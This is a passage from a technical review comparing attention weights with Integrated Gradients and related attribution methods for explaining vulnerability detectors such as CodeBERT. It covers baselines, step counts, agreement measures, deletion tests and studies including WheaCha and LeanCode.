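| SIG | 0.398 | 0.440 | 0.291 | 0.404 | 0.318 | 0.361 |

Switching to a mask baseline turns DIG's small lead over IG into a clear deficit, and the same happens with the other two models. Much of DIG's improvement may therefore have come from a bad baseline. SIG does better than IG in most cases, but with a mask baseline its advantage on RoBERTa is small, and on IMDB it does worse than IG.

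SIG also has a property that makes its success less surprising. Let $\bar{x}^{\,i}$ be the input with only token $i$ masked. Completeness then holds for each token separately:

$$\sum_j \text{SIG}_{ij}(x)=F(x)-F(\bar{x}^{\,i})$$

The left side is the token's total score before rescaling. The right side is the drop in the output when only that token is masked. Anyone can compute this drop by running the classifier on the original and masked inputs, without a path or gradients. A test that removes high-scoring tokens naturally favours a method that in effect scores tokens by removing them.

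SIG brings back the problem that IG was designed to solve. In the tiny classifier, removing either dangerous call leaves the output at 1, so SIG scores both calls at zero. SIG also loses completeness for the function as a whole, meaning that its line scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

### Too few steps, and the cost of more

A network's output rarely changes evenly along the path from the baseline to the input. Suppose the probability of "vulnerable" rises from 0.04 to 0.97 between $\alpha=0.10$ and $\alpha=0.12$. With 50 evenly spaced steps, only one or two points fall in that interval, so almost the entire explanation depends on gradients at inputs that are about 90% baseline. A slightly different spacing could give different scores, and their sum would probably not match the true difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline.

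Using more steps brings the sum of the attributions closer to the change in the model's output, but may do little else to improve the explanation. With BERT on SST2, Enguehard found that going from 50 to 250 steps reduced the average completeness error from 0.304 to 0.055 but raised comprehensiveness only from 0.345 to 0.352. For DIG, Sanyal and Ren reduced the error from 4.9% to 1.9% by adding midpoints to the path, but one of their quality measures became slightly worse.

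For one function, the cost compares with that of attention like this:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention scores | 1 | 0 |
| IG, 50 steps | 50 | 50 |
| IG, 300 steps | 300 | 300 |
| SIG, 10 steps, 510 tokens | 5,100 | 5,100 |

Checking the total takes two more forward passes, one at each end of the path. In *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which proposes gradient methods for large language models that need less computation, a forward pass for one example took 0.069 seconds and a backward pass 0.027 seconds. At those speeds, 50 steps run one after another would take 4.8 seconds, about 70 times as long as the single forward pass that attention needs. Enguehard needed around five days to run SIG on 2,000 IMDB reviews with RoBERTa, or more than three minutes per review.

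The usual answer to the objection that IG is slow is to process several steps in one batch, which saves time but needs more memory. Also, only the functions that a detector flags need explanations. For a model of CodeBERT's size, the extra computation for ordinary IG is inconvenient but not prohibitive.

It is less certain whether the extra passes are worthwhile. With a zero baseline and a single step, IG reduces to the gradient multiplied by the input. *Jacobian Scopes* compares this shortcut with 20-step IG on six language models and two text datasets. The test replaces the highest-scoring tokens with zero vectors and measures how far the probability of the correct next token falls. IG did clearly worse than the shortcut in six of the twelve model-dataset combinations, about equally well in five and clearly better in one. That one was a larger Gemma model on the translation dataset, where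 IG beat every other method. On the other dataset, IG had the lowest result of any attribution method for the same model. The paper suggests that the ranking of methods may depend on the architecture.

*GrAInS* (2025), by contrast, found IG more reliable than plain gradients or gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input. It used these attributions to pick the tokens that guide changes to a model's behaviour. Neither paper tests code classifiers, and their results together give no general reason to expect that integrating gradients along a path improves on using a single gradient.

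### Cancellation within a line

Two tokens that score +0.4 and −0.4 give their line a signed total of 0 but an absolute total of 0.8. The signed total suits a reader who wants the line's net effect on the prediction, and the absolute total suits one who wants to know where the classifier found evidence of any kind.

Using absolute values also has a drawback, because small random errors no longer cancel. In a line of twenty tokens that score +0.02 or −0.02 at random, the signed total will usually be close to zero, but the absolute total is always 0.4. Long lines therefore have an advantage, as they do with attention scores.

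Pintore and colleagues found that using absolute values barely changed their results, which is reassuring but limited evidence. Overlap with the labelled lines was low for every method and averaged over many functions, so individual rankings could have changed a good deal without affecting the average. They also rescaled each function's line scores to lie between 0 and 1. If they mapped the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, signed scores of 0.6, 0 and −0.2 would become 1, 0.25 and 0, so a line whose token scores cancel out to 0 would still get some credit.

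*Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) avoids choosing between the two sums by giving each segment of a language model's written reasoning two scores, one for strength, based on absolute IG values, and one for how consistently its tokens' IG values share a sign. Lines of code could be scored the same way. One simple measure of consistency divides the size of the signed sum by the absolute sum, which gives 0 for the line with +0.4 and −0.4 and 1 for a line whose tokens all have the same sign.

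### What the impossibility theorem proves

Better baselines and paths do not change the axioms, which may themselves be the problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who wants to infer from a feature's score how the model behaves near the input, for example whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the output.

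The theorem fixes an input $x$, a feature $j$, a radius $\delta$ and two candidate behaviours, $g^{(0)}$ and $g^{(1)}$, for the output as feature $j$ moves within $\delta$ of its current value. It then makes three assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function.
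- Feature $j$ can vary continuously over an interval that extends beyond the radius, and the baseline has some weight in the part of that interval outside the radius.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain every function that follows $g^{(0)}$ or $g^{(1)}$ within the radius and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, every rule for deciding between the two behaviours from the scores alone satisfies

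$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the probability of recognising $g^{(1)}$, and specificity is the probability of recognising $g^{(0)}$, each taken for the model in the class where it is lowest. No rule can guarantee a higher total of the two than a coin flip, which achieves 50% on each. A rule with 90% sensitivity therefore has at most 10% specificity.

An example with one feature, whose baseline is 0 and input is 1, shows why. Model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 0.5. Model B's output rises from 0 to 0.75 at the midpoint and then falls to 0.5. Completeness forces the score to equal the total change in output, so the feature scores 0.5 in both models. Near the input, however, a small increase in the feature raises A's output and lowers B's. The scores don't reflect this difference because they also include changes in output far from the input.

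Despite the theorem, IG still correctly divides the difference in output between the input and the baseline among the features. For linear models, it also identifies local behaviour. Plain gradients describe the effect of sufficiently small changes in any differentiable model. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that users can detect whether a model responds to a feature by evaluating it directly at enough nearby points, provided the output's rate of change is limited. In their example with ten features, achieving over 90% sensitivity without false alarms takes roughly 20,000 evaluations.

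A guarantee for the least favourable model is also weak evidence about the networks that training produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing on almost all of them. Plain gradients and other local methods did better on some tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The experiments didn't include text or code.

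For code, the theorem applies most directly to small changes in an embedding, which don't correspond to any edit a programmer could make. A developer is more likely to ask what would happen to the label if a bounded copy replaced the call to `strcpy`. IG doesn't generally show this either. It gives each call in the tiny classifier 0.5, although removing just one changes nothing. The theorem doesn't cover attention scores because they aren't complete, but that's no reason to trust them more.

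The theorem concerns only whether a model's behaviour can be inferred from the scores of complete and linear attribution methods. Later papers sometimes describe it too broadly. Sarpong and Commey, for example, present it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different impossibility result, in which attribution to single features fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for scores assigned to groups of features. This suggests scoring the declaration of a small buffer and the unchecked copy into it as a pair, though someone would first have to decide which lines belong together.

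### The audit of Qwen

In the LIG audit of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct by Hannan, the example programs in the prompt supplied about half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and vulnerable tokens made up fewer than 2%. The thesis treats this as a sign that the model isn't reliable, but the prompt lengths change the picture:

| | PyVul Python | SVEN Python | PyVul JS/TS | NodeMedic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
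| Examples, share of prompt | 77% | 75% | 82% | 71% |
| Examples, share of top 50 | 48% | 48% | 53% | 44% |
| Vulnerable tokens, share of prompt | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Vulnerable tokens, share of top 50 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Mean rank of vulnerable tokens, correct answer | 787 | 584 | 765 | 1,300 |
| Mean rank of vulnerable tokens, wrong answer | 1,004 | 714 | 1,220 | 1,605 |
| Mean rank expected by chance | 894 | 597 | 1,104 | 1,346 |

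The top-50 shares are for vulnerable functions that the model correctly flagged. The examples appear in the top 50 less often than their length alone would predict, so the headline figure is no evidence that they dominated the decision. Vulnerable tokens also appear there slightly less often than expected by chance. Their mean rank is a little better than chance when the model is right and worse when it is wrong.

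The remaining half or so of the top 50 tokens must lie in the function under test or in the roughly 120 tokens of instructions. Hannan doesn't give the split, but the PyVul Python results allow a rough estimate. Among the 50 highest-scoring tokens of the tested function alone, 10.6% were vulnerable. If the same share held for the function's tokens in the overall top 50, about four of the 50 would come from the function and about 22 from the instructions.

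This could be because the baseline replaces the entire prompt with zero vectors, including the request for a yes-or-no verdict. LIG's attributions therefore reflect why the model answers the question at all as well as why it answers "yes", and much of that attribution belongs to the instructions. A baseline that kept the instructions and examples and replaced only the tested function with zero vectors would come closer to showing what a developer wants to know.

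The low scores of the vulnerable tokens therefore have at least two explanations. The model may not have used those tokens, in which case the LIG scores are faithful. Or the model may have used them, and the scores are wrong because of the baseline, the path or the length of the prompt. The table can't show which explanation is right, because both would produce the same scores. Hannan acknowledges that LIG may be the wrong tool for long prompts, and adds that a vulnerability is often a missing check, which leaves no token to score.

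On PyVul Python, the model flagged 148 of 295 vulnerable functions, and its precision of 64.9% implies that it also flagged about 80 of the 295 repaired ones. If the test set kept each function together with its repaired version, the model flagged the vulnerable version but not the repaired one in at least 68 pairs. In those pairs, the repair changed the answer, either directly or by changing the choice of examples. Running LIG on just these functions, with the same examples for both versions, would be a fairer test, because the answer would then be sure to depend on the code that the repair changed.

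## Whether the two methods pick the same lines

If attention and IG give a developer different lists of important lines for the same function, the two methods agree on only part of each list, or none of it. How often the lists differ depends on how agreement is defined.

### Measures of agreement

Rank correlation compares complete rankings. Kendall's τ, a common version, takes every pair of lines and checks whether both methods put the same line higher. If a function has $n$ lines, $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then, leaving ties aside,

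$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings, and it averages 0 for unrelated rankings. A τ of 0.2 means the two methods put 60% of the pairs in the same order.

Few people read a ranking to the end. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, who typically looked at the top five to ten features. Top-k overlap measures agreement on such a list. If $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the sets of the $k$ highest-scoring lines under two methods, it is

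$$\frac{|T_A\cap T_B|}{k}$$

Two random lists of $k$ lines from a function of $n$ lines share an average of $k/n$ of their entries, so for a fixed $k$, chance overlap is higher in shorter functions. With ten lines on each list, it is about 10% for a function of 96 lines and 83% for one of 12.

Sign agreement counts only the lines that are on both lists and have the same sign in both. Of the 25 data scientists, 19 regarded opposite signs as a disagreement. Attention weights have no sign, so this measure doesn't apply to them. If they were all treated as positive, it would only count the shared lines with a positive IG score.

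### A ten-line example

Suppose line 4 of a ten-line function is vulnerable. The three lines with the highest attention scores are 4, 1 and 7, and the three with the highest IG scores are 4, 9 and 2. Both methods rank the vulnerable line first, so they get the same result on a localisation test. But the two lists share only that line, so their top-3 overlap is 0.33, barely above the 0.30 expected by chance.

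These lists barely constrain the rank correlation, τ. Attention ranks lines 1 and 7 above lines 9 and 2, and IG does the opposite, so the two methods order at least four of the 45 pairs differently. If they order the other 41 the same way, τ is 0.82. If the rankings are reversed except for line 4, only the nine pairs that include line 4 match, and τ is −0.60.

The overlap also depends on how negative scores are ranked. Suppose lines 4, 9 and 2 have IG scores of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.15, and line 1, a length check, has a score of −0.30. Ranking by absolute value changes IG's top three from lines 4, 9 and 2 to lines 4, 1 and 9, which doubles the overlap with attention to 0.67. Line 1 is now in both top threes, but only IG shows that it counted against "vulnerable".

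Averages over many functions hide the same differences, so similar localisation results don't show that two methods agree. In the LineVul comparison, attention had a Top-10 Accuracy of 65% and LIG 53%. Both methods could therefore have succeeded in as few as 18% of the functions or as many as 53%. In the first case, exactly one method succeeded in 82% of the functions, and in the second, 12%. Even where both succeeded, they may have found different labelled lines.

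### No direct measurement on code

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published figure for how far attention and IG agree on lines of code. Fu and Tantithamthavorn ran both methods on one classifier, and Pintore and colleagues ran attention, AttnLRP and IG on several. Both teams compared each method with the labelled lines, and Pintore and colleagues did so using a measure they call Detection Alignment. The methods could be compared directly using the saved line scores, without any new training.

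A comparison of attention with Integrated Gradients (IG) would have to specify which attention scores it used. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, studied models that write code from a description and found no consensus on how to combine layers and heads. Some earlier studies had used attention from only the first layer, while others had summed it across all layers. The paper therefore tested six ways of computing attention scores. If first-layer and last-layer attention pick few of the same lines, a low overlap between one of them and IG is weak evidence about attention in general.

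The two methods could also agree because summing token scores favours long lines, even if neither method's scores contain any information about the classifier. The overlap between attention and IG therefore needs to be compared with each method's overlap with a ranking of lines by token count. Line length should have less effect on signed IG scores, because positive and negative scores can cancel out within a line.

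Ganz, Rall and colleagues (2023), in *Hunting for Truth*, give an example of disagreement on real code, though with other explanation methods and a classifier that reads code as a graph. The classifier flagged a flaw in libxml2, an XML library. A string-length counter overflows on line 6, line 23 stores the resulting negative size, and line 31 copies data into a memory block that is too small. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, marked lines 6 and 8. Grad-CAM, another gradient method, marked line 23, and GNNExplainer, a method for graph networks, marked code close to the crash on line 31. Lines 6 and 23 are both steps in the same bug, so two methods can each mark a useful line even when they mark none of the same lines. Ganz and colleagues instead present the disagreement as an inconsistency that leaves a developer unable to interpret the finding.

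### Rank correlations on English text

The nearest measurement of attention against IG comes from English text classifiers. Neely, Schouten and colleagues published it first as a workshop paper, *Order in the Court* (2021), and then at greater length in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022). For the longer version they trained DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and a Bi-LSTM on five datasets. IMDb and SST-2 contain film reviews. MNLI and SNLI ask whether one sentence follows from another, and Quora asks whether two questions are duplicates. They trained three copies of each model and explained 500 test texts per copy. For DistilBERT they used the start token's attention rollout, and for the Bi-LSTM its raw attention weights. IG ran from a padding baseline. These are the average values of Kendall's τ between IG and other methods, over all tokens:

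| Dataset | DistilBERT: attention | DistilBERT: DeepLIFT | DistilBERT: GradientSHAP | Bi-LSTM: attention | Bi-LSTM: DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| SST-2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| MNLI | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Quora | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| SNLI | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

On DistilBERT, attention and IG rank between 53% and 59% of token pairs in the same order, which is not much better than chance. But DeepLIFT agrees with IG no better than attention does, and even GradientSHAP, which builds on IG, reaches an agreement score of only about 0.5. The low agreement on this transformer therefore doesn't count against attention in particular. On film reviews with the Bi-LSTM, however, IG and DeepLIFT largely agree with each other, while attention agrees with neither.

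Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop judging attention by its correlation with other methods, as Jain and Wallace had done. If the other methods don't agree among themselves, none can serve as the standard. They also object to Kendall's τ as the measure, because it gives a pair of unimportant tokens as much weight as a pair of important ones, and the order of tokens with scores near zero may be mostly noise. In one SST-2 sentence, most methods highlighted roughly the same words, yet the average τ across all methods was 0.01.

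The padding baseline may also have lowered IG's agreement with everything else, since Enguehard found it a poor choice for film reviews. Another possible cause is that the two methods favour different kinds of token. In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026), which used DistilBERT and SST-2, attention rollout often favoured the start token and punctuation, while IG favoured words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". Kancharla gives no agreement figures.

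### Top-k overlap and signs

Krishna and colleagues used measures closer to what a developer sees, but their six methods did not include attention. On an LSTM news classifier, they compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words had the same position in both rankings. Two random rankings of 44 words would agree on about 2%, so a result below 10% can still be better than chance. The plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input shared 61% of their top words, regardless of position, where chance would give about 25%.

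Krishna and colleagues' results on other data varied with the setting. On a dataset with seven features, they compared the top five, but two random lists of five would share 71% of their features on average. On images, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP, which both remove parts of the input and record the effect, was 0.90 when the features were large patches. The correlation between IG and SmoothGrad was 0.001 on single pixels. They suggest that agreement depends on feature size, in which case methods would agree more on lines of code than on tokens. But the two image results also involve different methods, so this remains a guess.

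In *Beyond Attention*, Nelson (2026) directly compared attention and IG on a transformer trained to distinguish patients with inflammatory bowel disease from healthy people by their gut bacteria. Each of the model's 1,662 input tokens combines a bacterial species with its abundance. Nelson used IG to explain the difference between the "disease" and "healthy" logits, with zero abundance as the baseline, and aggregated the scores over correctly classified samples. Of the 15 species with the most start-token attention, four were among the 15 strongest signs of health according to IG, and one was among the strongest signs of disease.

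Five matches out of 15 is far more than chance would produce if most of the species remained in the ranking, so attention and IG agree to some extent on which species mattered. But according to IG, reading the attention list as evidence of disease would be wrong for most of the matching species, including the top two on the list. The scores are aggregates, so agreement on individual samples could be higher or lower.

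### Is one of them wrong?

Suppose both methods estimate the same quantity, such as how much deleting a line lowers the probability of "vulnerable". Each line then has one correct rank, so if the two rankings differ, at least one is wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which one, and both may be wrong. The methods could also agree and still be wrong, for example if both favour long lines.

The alternative is that the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share four choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the path, and the way they perturb the input. They propose checking possible causes in order:

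1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, such as tokens or lines.
2. Compare their baselines and their definitions of an absent feature.
3. Estimate each method's numerical error by running it with more steps or samples.
4. Report a real disagreement only if the earlier checks find no difference that could explain it.

Two IG runs can fail the first check if one explains the probability and the other the difference between the logits. The check can't be applied to attention weights, because reading them doesn't involve choosing an output. They also involve no baseline or path. An attention weight describes how one head mixes tokens, while an IG score is a share of a change in the output. In the earlier three-token example, `strcpy` received the most attention but had a very short value vector, so a high attention score and a low IG score for it could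 both be correct.

Attention weights also describe pairs of tokens. *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?* (2023), a study of vulnerability detectors, describes them as useful because they can connect several locations in the code. A large weight between a buffer's declaration and the call that fills it might reflect such a connection. Summing columns to get line scores discards that connection, so some of the disagreement with IG may come from the summing rather than the weights.

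Attention may differ from output-based methods partly because it has no target class. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* gives preliminary evidence for this from selected sentences. It compares attention with Shapley interaction values, which measure the joint effect of two features on the output. Raw attention weights correlated weakly and inconsistently with these values. The gradients of the output with respect to the attention weights correlated more strongly, and in more layers and heads.

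Taken strictly, however, Sarpong and Commey's rule would make few disagreements between methods informative. Their taxonomy describes an attribution method by five choices, so two methods that share the four in the rule can differ only in the fifth, which is how they pass credit back through the network, or in numerical error. The rule could also be used to defend almost any ranking. For example, sorting lines by length also measures something different from IG, but that difference doesn't justify using length to explain a prediction.

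Fu and Tantithamthavorn treat high attention as a sign that a token contributed to the prediction, and people interpret high IG scores the same way. On that interpretation, the two rankings in the ten-line example conflict, because attention implies that line 7 contributed more than line 9 and IG implies the reverse. Changing each line and running the classifier again might settle which line contributed more, which no correlation between the rankings can do.

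## Which method better tracks what the classifier uses

A deletion test removes the lines that a method ranks highest and runs the classifier again. It needs only a ranking, so it can compare any two methods on the same classifier.

### The deletion test

For a function $x$ that the classifier labels vulnerable, the test works as follows:

1. Record the output $F(x)$, usually the probability of "vulnerable".
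2. Rank the lines by one method's scores and take the $k$ highest, $r_k$.
3. Remove those lines and run the classifier on the rest, $x\setminus r_k$.
4. Run the classifier on the lines $r_k$ alone.
5. Repeat for other values of $k$, other functions and the other method, and average the results.

Steps 3 and 4 give two measures, which Sarpong and Commey credit to a 2020 benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues:

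$$\text{comprehensiveness}=F(x)-F(x\setminus r_k)\qquad\text{sufficiency}=F(x)-F(r_k)$$

High comprehensiveness means that the prediction depends on the top lines. Lower sufficiency is better, because a value near zero means that the top lines alone produce almost the same output.

Suppose a classifier gives `greet` a probability of 0.90. Method A ranks lines 3 and 1 highest, and method B ranks lines 3 and 2 highest. With invented outputs, the test might give:

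| Method | Top two lines | Output without them | Comprehensiveness | Output with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 and 1 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| B | 3 and 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Method B does better on both measures, although its two lines have only 14 tokens and method A's have 17. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) notes that comprehensiveness rises with the share of words removed. A method that ranks long lines higher, as attention received does, therefore has an unfair advantage if the test removes a fixed number of lines. A fairer test removes the same number of tokens for each method and includes a random ranking and a ranking by line length.

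Testing only one value of $k$ can also be misleading. In the tiny classifier, removing either dangerous call alone gives a comprehensiveness of 0, even though keeping only that call gives perfect sufficiency. Comprehensiveness reaches 1 only when the test removes both calls.

Results from different papers are hard to compare. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides the drop by the original output, which would turn method A's 0.55 into 0.61. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) swaps the names of the two measures. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) argues that sufficiency can rank attribution methods, but a high or low value means little by itself because it also reflects the influence of the removed text.

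### What deletion does to code

Removing line 2 of `greet` leaves a call that copies text into an undeclared variable, and removing line 5 leaves the function without its closing brace. CodeBERT accepts any sequence of tokens, so it still returns a probability, but its training data will have contained few functions like these. If the probability falls, the missing line may have mattered to the prediction, or the damage to the code may have changed the output. The sufficiency test damages the code more, since it may leave only two statements with no function around them.

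*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines faithfulness to require that scores predict what happens when someone changes the input, and that the model's training covered inputs changed in that way. By this standard, a deletion test on an ordinary code classifier is invalid, whichever method scores higher, because the classifier wasn't trained on code with parts deleted.

If a function exceeds the 510-token limit, deleting lines near the top brings in code from the end that the classifier had not received before, and the output may change because of that code. Replacing tokens with mask tokens keeps the remaining code in place, but long runs of masks are also unlike the training data.

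The choice of replacement can also favour one of the methods. A test that replaces tokens with IG's baseline measures something close to what IG was designed to estimate, while a test that sets attention weights to zero directly changes the values used as attention scores. Using several kinds of replacement makes this bias less likely to decide the result.

### Tests on text and image models

In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) compared attention and IG directly. They averaged results over three ways of removing tokens: deleting them, masking them and cutting off the attention they receive. Besides the usual deletion measures, they tested whether a score has the right sign. For each input, they removed the token or image region with the largest absolute score. They counted a violation if the score was positive but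 the model became more confident, or if the score was negative but the model became less confident.

On BUTD, a model that answers questions about images, raw attention had violations in about 40% of cases and IG in only 4%. IG did worse elsewhere, with 23% on a convolutional network with attention. Liu and colleagues also multiplied attention by all or part of its gradient to find out what raw attention lacked:

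| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The gradient's sign alone removes a third to a half of the violations, and the full gradient removes most of them. The ordinary deletion measures didn't reveal the problem. On two of the image models, raw attention did about as well as attention times gradient, or better, on sufficiency and on a measure that removes progressively more of the input.

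Attention weights are always positive, so the test counts every strongly attended token that weighs against the label as a violation, even if attention correctly identified it as influential. This is a fair objection to the test if attention is read only as a measure of influence. It doesn't apply to LineVul, which presents the highest-scoring lines as the likely reasons for the label "vulnerable".

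These results may not carry over to CodeBERT. The text models were LSTMs and convolutional networks, and the only transformers were models for answering questions about images. Violations also became more common for almost every method as Liu and colleagues added layers to the text models, so a twelve-layer code classifier could give worse results for both attention and IG.

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) tested the gradient multiplied by the input, a one-step approximation of IG, but not IG itself or attention. The study masked 0% to 100% of the tokens in steps of ten percentage points, in order of their scores, and measured how quickly performance fell. Gradient-based methods did best on this test.

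Atanasova and colleagues' results depended heavily on how they combined a token's embedding coordinates into one score. For BERT, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, gradient times input averaged 0.796 across all their quality measures when they took the length of the vector, but only 0.364 when they took the mean. Random scores averaged 0.201. IG normally sums the coordinates, which ranks tokens exactly as the mean does. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging smooths out the differences between tokens. Taking the length might therefore improve IG's results too, but it would discard the sign and completeness, two of the main reasons for using IG.

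*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) studies language models after removing some of their attention layers. It uses LIME and Kernel SHAP, citing an older benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues as evidence that such methods give more comprehensive explanations than attention does. Neither method is IG, so this choice doesn't directly show whether IG tracks what the classifier uses better than attention does.

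### WheaCha

A ranking doesn't set a cutoff between important and unimportant tokens. In *WheaCha*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) instead look for the smallest part of a program that decides a prediction, which they call the wheat; the rest is the chaff. The model must make the same prediction from the wheat alone and a different one when the wheat is removed.

Trying every combination of tokens would take too long, so their tool searches in two stages:

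1. It splits the program into statements and tests each one alone, then pairs, then groups of three, until it finds the smallest group that meets both conditions. In more than a million programs, three statements were always enough.
2. Within that group, it deletes tokens or replaces them with names that the model has never seen. It keeps each change that preserves both conditions and stops when no further change is possible.

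In the paper's main example, a model had to guess the name of a Java method that adds an item to a list. It correctly predicted `addItem`, and the wheat was `mItems.add();`. A line that logs the text "Add item;" was also enough to produce this prediction, but removing the line barely changed the model's output, so it wasn't part of the wheat. None of IG's five highest-scoring tokens belonged to the wheat. One was `mItems`, but presumably from another line.

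Wang and colleagues tested whether the fragments in their search were too unnatural for the models to handle. An existing procedure, ROAR, retrains the model on inputs with the important features removed, but it then tests a different model from the one that needs explaining. Wang and colleagues retrained each model on programs like the fragments, after 458 students and 84 professional developers had checked the labels, then repeated the search and compared the results. For CodeBERT, the wheat was identical before and after retraining in 96.5% of programs, which is good evidence that the models could handle the fragments.

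They applied the method to four models. code2vec and seq-GNN predict method names, GGNN finds wrongly used variables, and CodeBERT writes documentation. CodeBERT is the only transformer, and in this experiment it generates text instead of assigning a label. To test the attribution methods, they took each method's top 10% to 90% of features and counted the programs in which these included the entire wheat. The results for CodeBERT were:

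| Features taken | Attention | IG | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 42.0% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Top 30% | 48.4% | 10.3% | 11.5% |
| Top 50% | 52.0% | 13.1% | 15.7% |
| Top 70% | 58.2% | 20.9% | 27.3% |
| Top 90% | 63.1% | 29.5% | 73.6% |

Attention also led on the other three models up to the top 70%. At 90%, SHAP overtook it on every model except code2vec.

IG's last figure is suspiciously low. The wheat for CodeBERT averages about seven tokens, and a random 90% of a program's tokens would include all seven about 48% of the time. IG's top 90% included all the wheat in only 29.5% of programs, so in most programs at least one important token ranked in the bottom tenth. Wang and colleagues may have ranked tokens by signed score, which would place tokens with strongly negative scores last even if they had large effects. If so, ranking by absolute value could improve IG's result considerably.

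Wang and colleagues say they used only the 79,208 programs for which an exhaustive search had confirmed that the wheat was as small as possible. Their breakdown assigns all of these programs to four models, none of which is CodeBERT or GGNN, so it is unclear which programs the CodeBERT figures describe. Their description of the comparison also doesn't specify which layers or heads the attention scores came from.

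The definition of the wheat doesn't obviously favour either method, because it depends only on the model's predictions and not on attention weights or gradients. The requirement to cover the wheat completely may still work against IG. In the earlier example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$, the wheat contains both features, but IG gives $x_2$ no credit. Attention often gives punctuation high scores, so it could also have an advantage if the wheat includes the parentheses and semicolon in `mItems.add();`.

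The definition would also be difficult to apply to a vulnerability detector. If the detector labels an empty function "not vulnerable", removing code from a safe function will often leave its label unchanged, so the function may have no wheat at all. The method suits "vulnerable" predictions better, which are the ones developers usually want explained.

WheaCha provides the strongest evidence that attention is better than IG at identifying what a code model uses. The gap is large and appears in all four models, but the doubts about ranking and data are serious enough that researchers should repeat the comparison on a classifier before relying on the result.

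### Removing tokens in code search

*LeanCode* uses a different test, removing the tokens with the least attention and checking how well a classifier works with the rest. This resembles a sufficiency test that keeps between half and nine tenths of the code. The classifier is CodeBERT, which is trained for Java code search on complete functions and receives shortened ones only in the test.

The results below are mean reciprocal ranks. A search scores 1 if the right function comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. With complete functions, CodeBERT scored 0.726.

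| Tokens removed | DietCode | DietCode's removal procedure with LeanCode's scores | LeanCode | SlimCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.663 | 0.701 | 0.728 | 0.731 |
| 20% | 0.598 | 0.703 | 0.719 | 0.726 |
| 30% | 0.529 | 0.702 | 0.716 | 0.700 |
| 40% | 0.502 | 0.696 | 0.697 | 0.632 |
| 50% | 0.429 | 0.682 | 0.688 | 0.594 |

The *LeanCode* experiments separate the effect of the scores from that of the removal procedure. With half the tokens removed, replacing DietCode's attention scores with LeanCode's raised the result from 0.429 to 0.682, and also changing the procedure added only 0.006. Both sets of scores come from attention, so how a method computes scores from attention can matter a great deal.

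SlimCode's hand-written rules do as well as LeanCode's attention scores until 20% of the tokens are removed, apparently because removing brackets and separators first is enough up to that point. But at 50%, LeanCode leads by 0.094, which suggests that its scores contain information about useful tokens that these rules lack.

The experiment doesn't include random removal or Integrated Gradients, so it can't show whether attention is better than Integrated Gradients. Truncation may also affect the results. *LeanCode* gives it as the reason removing some tokens can improve the search, but the test functions average 113 tokens, so most probably fit within the limit. Since LeanCode's scores are averages, the results support attention only as a guide to which tokens tend to be useful for matching code with descriptions.

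### Faithful scores that miss the bug

*Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measures faithfulness and localisation on the same vulnerability detectors. Its main measure of faithfulness is fidelity, the drop in the predicted probability of "vulnerable" after removing the features that an explanation ranks highest. Fidelity is therefore a form of comprehensiveness. Localisation is measured as the share of vulnerability-triggering statements that the explanation covers.

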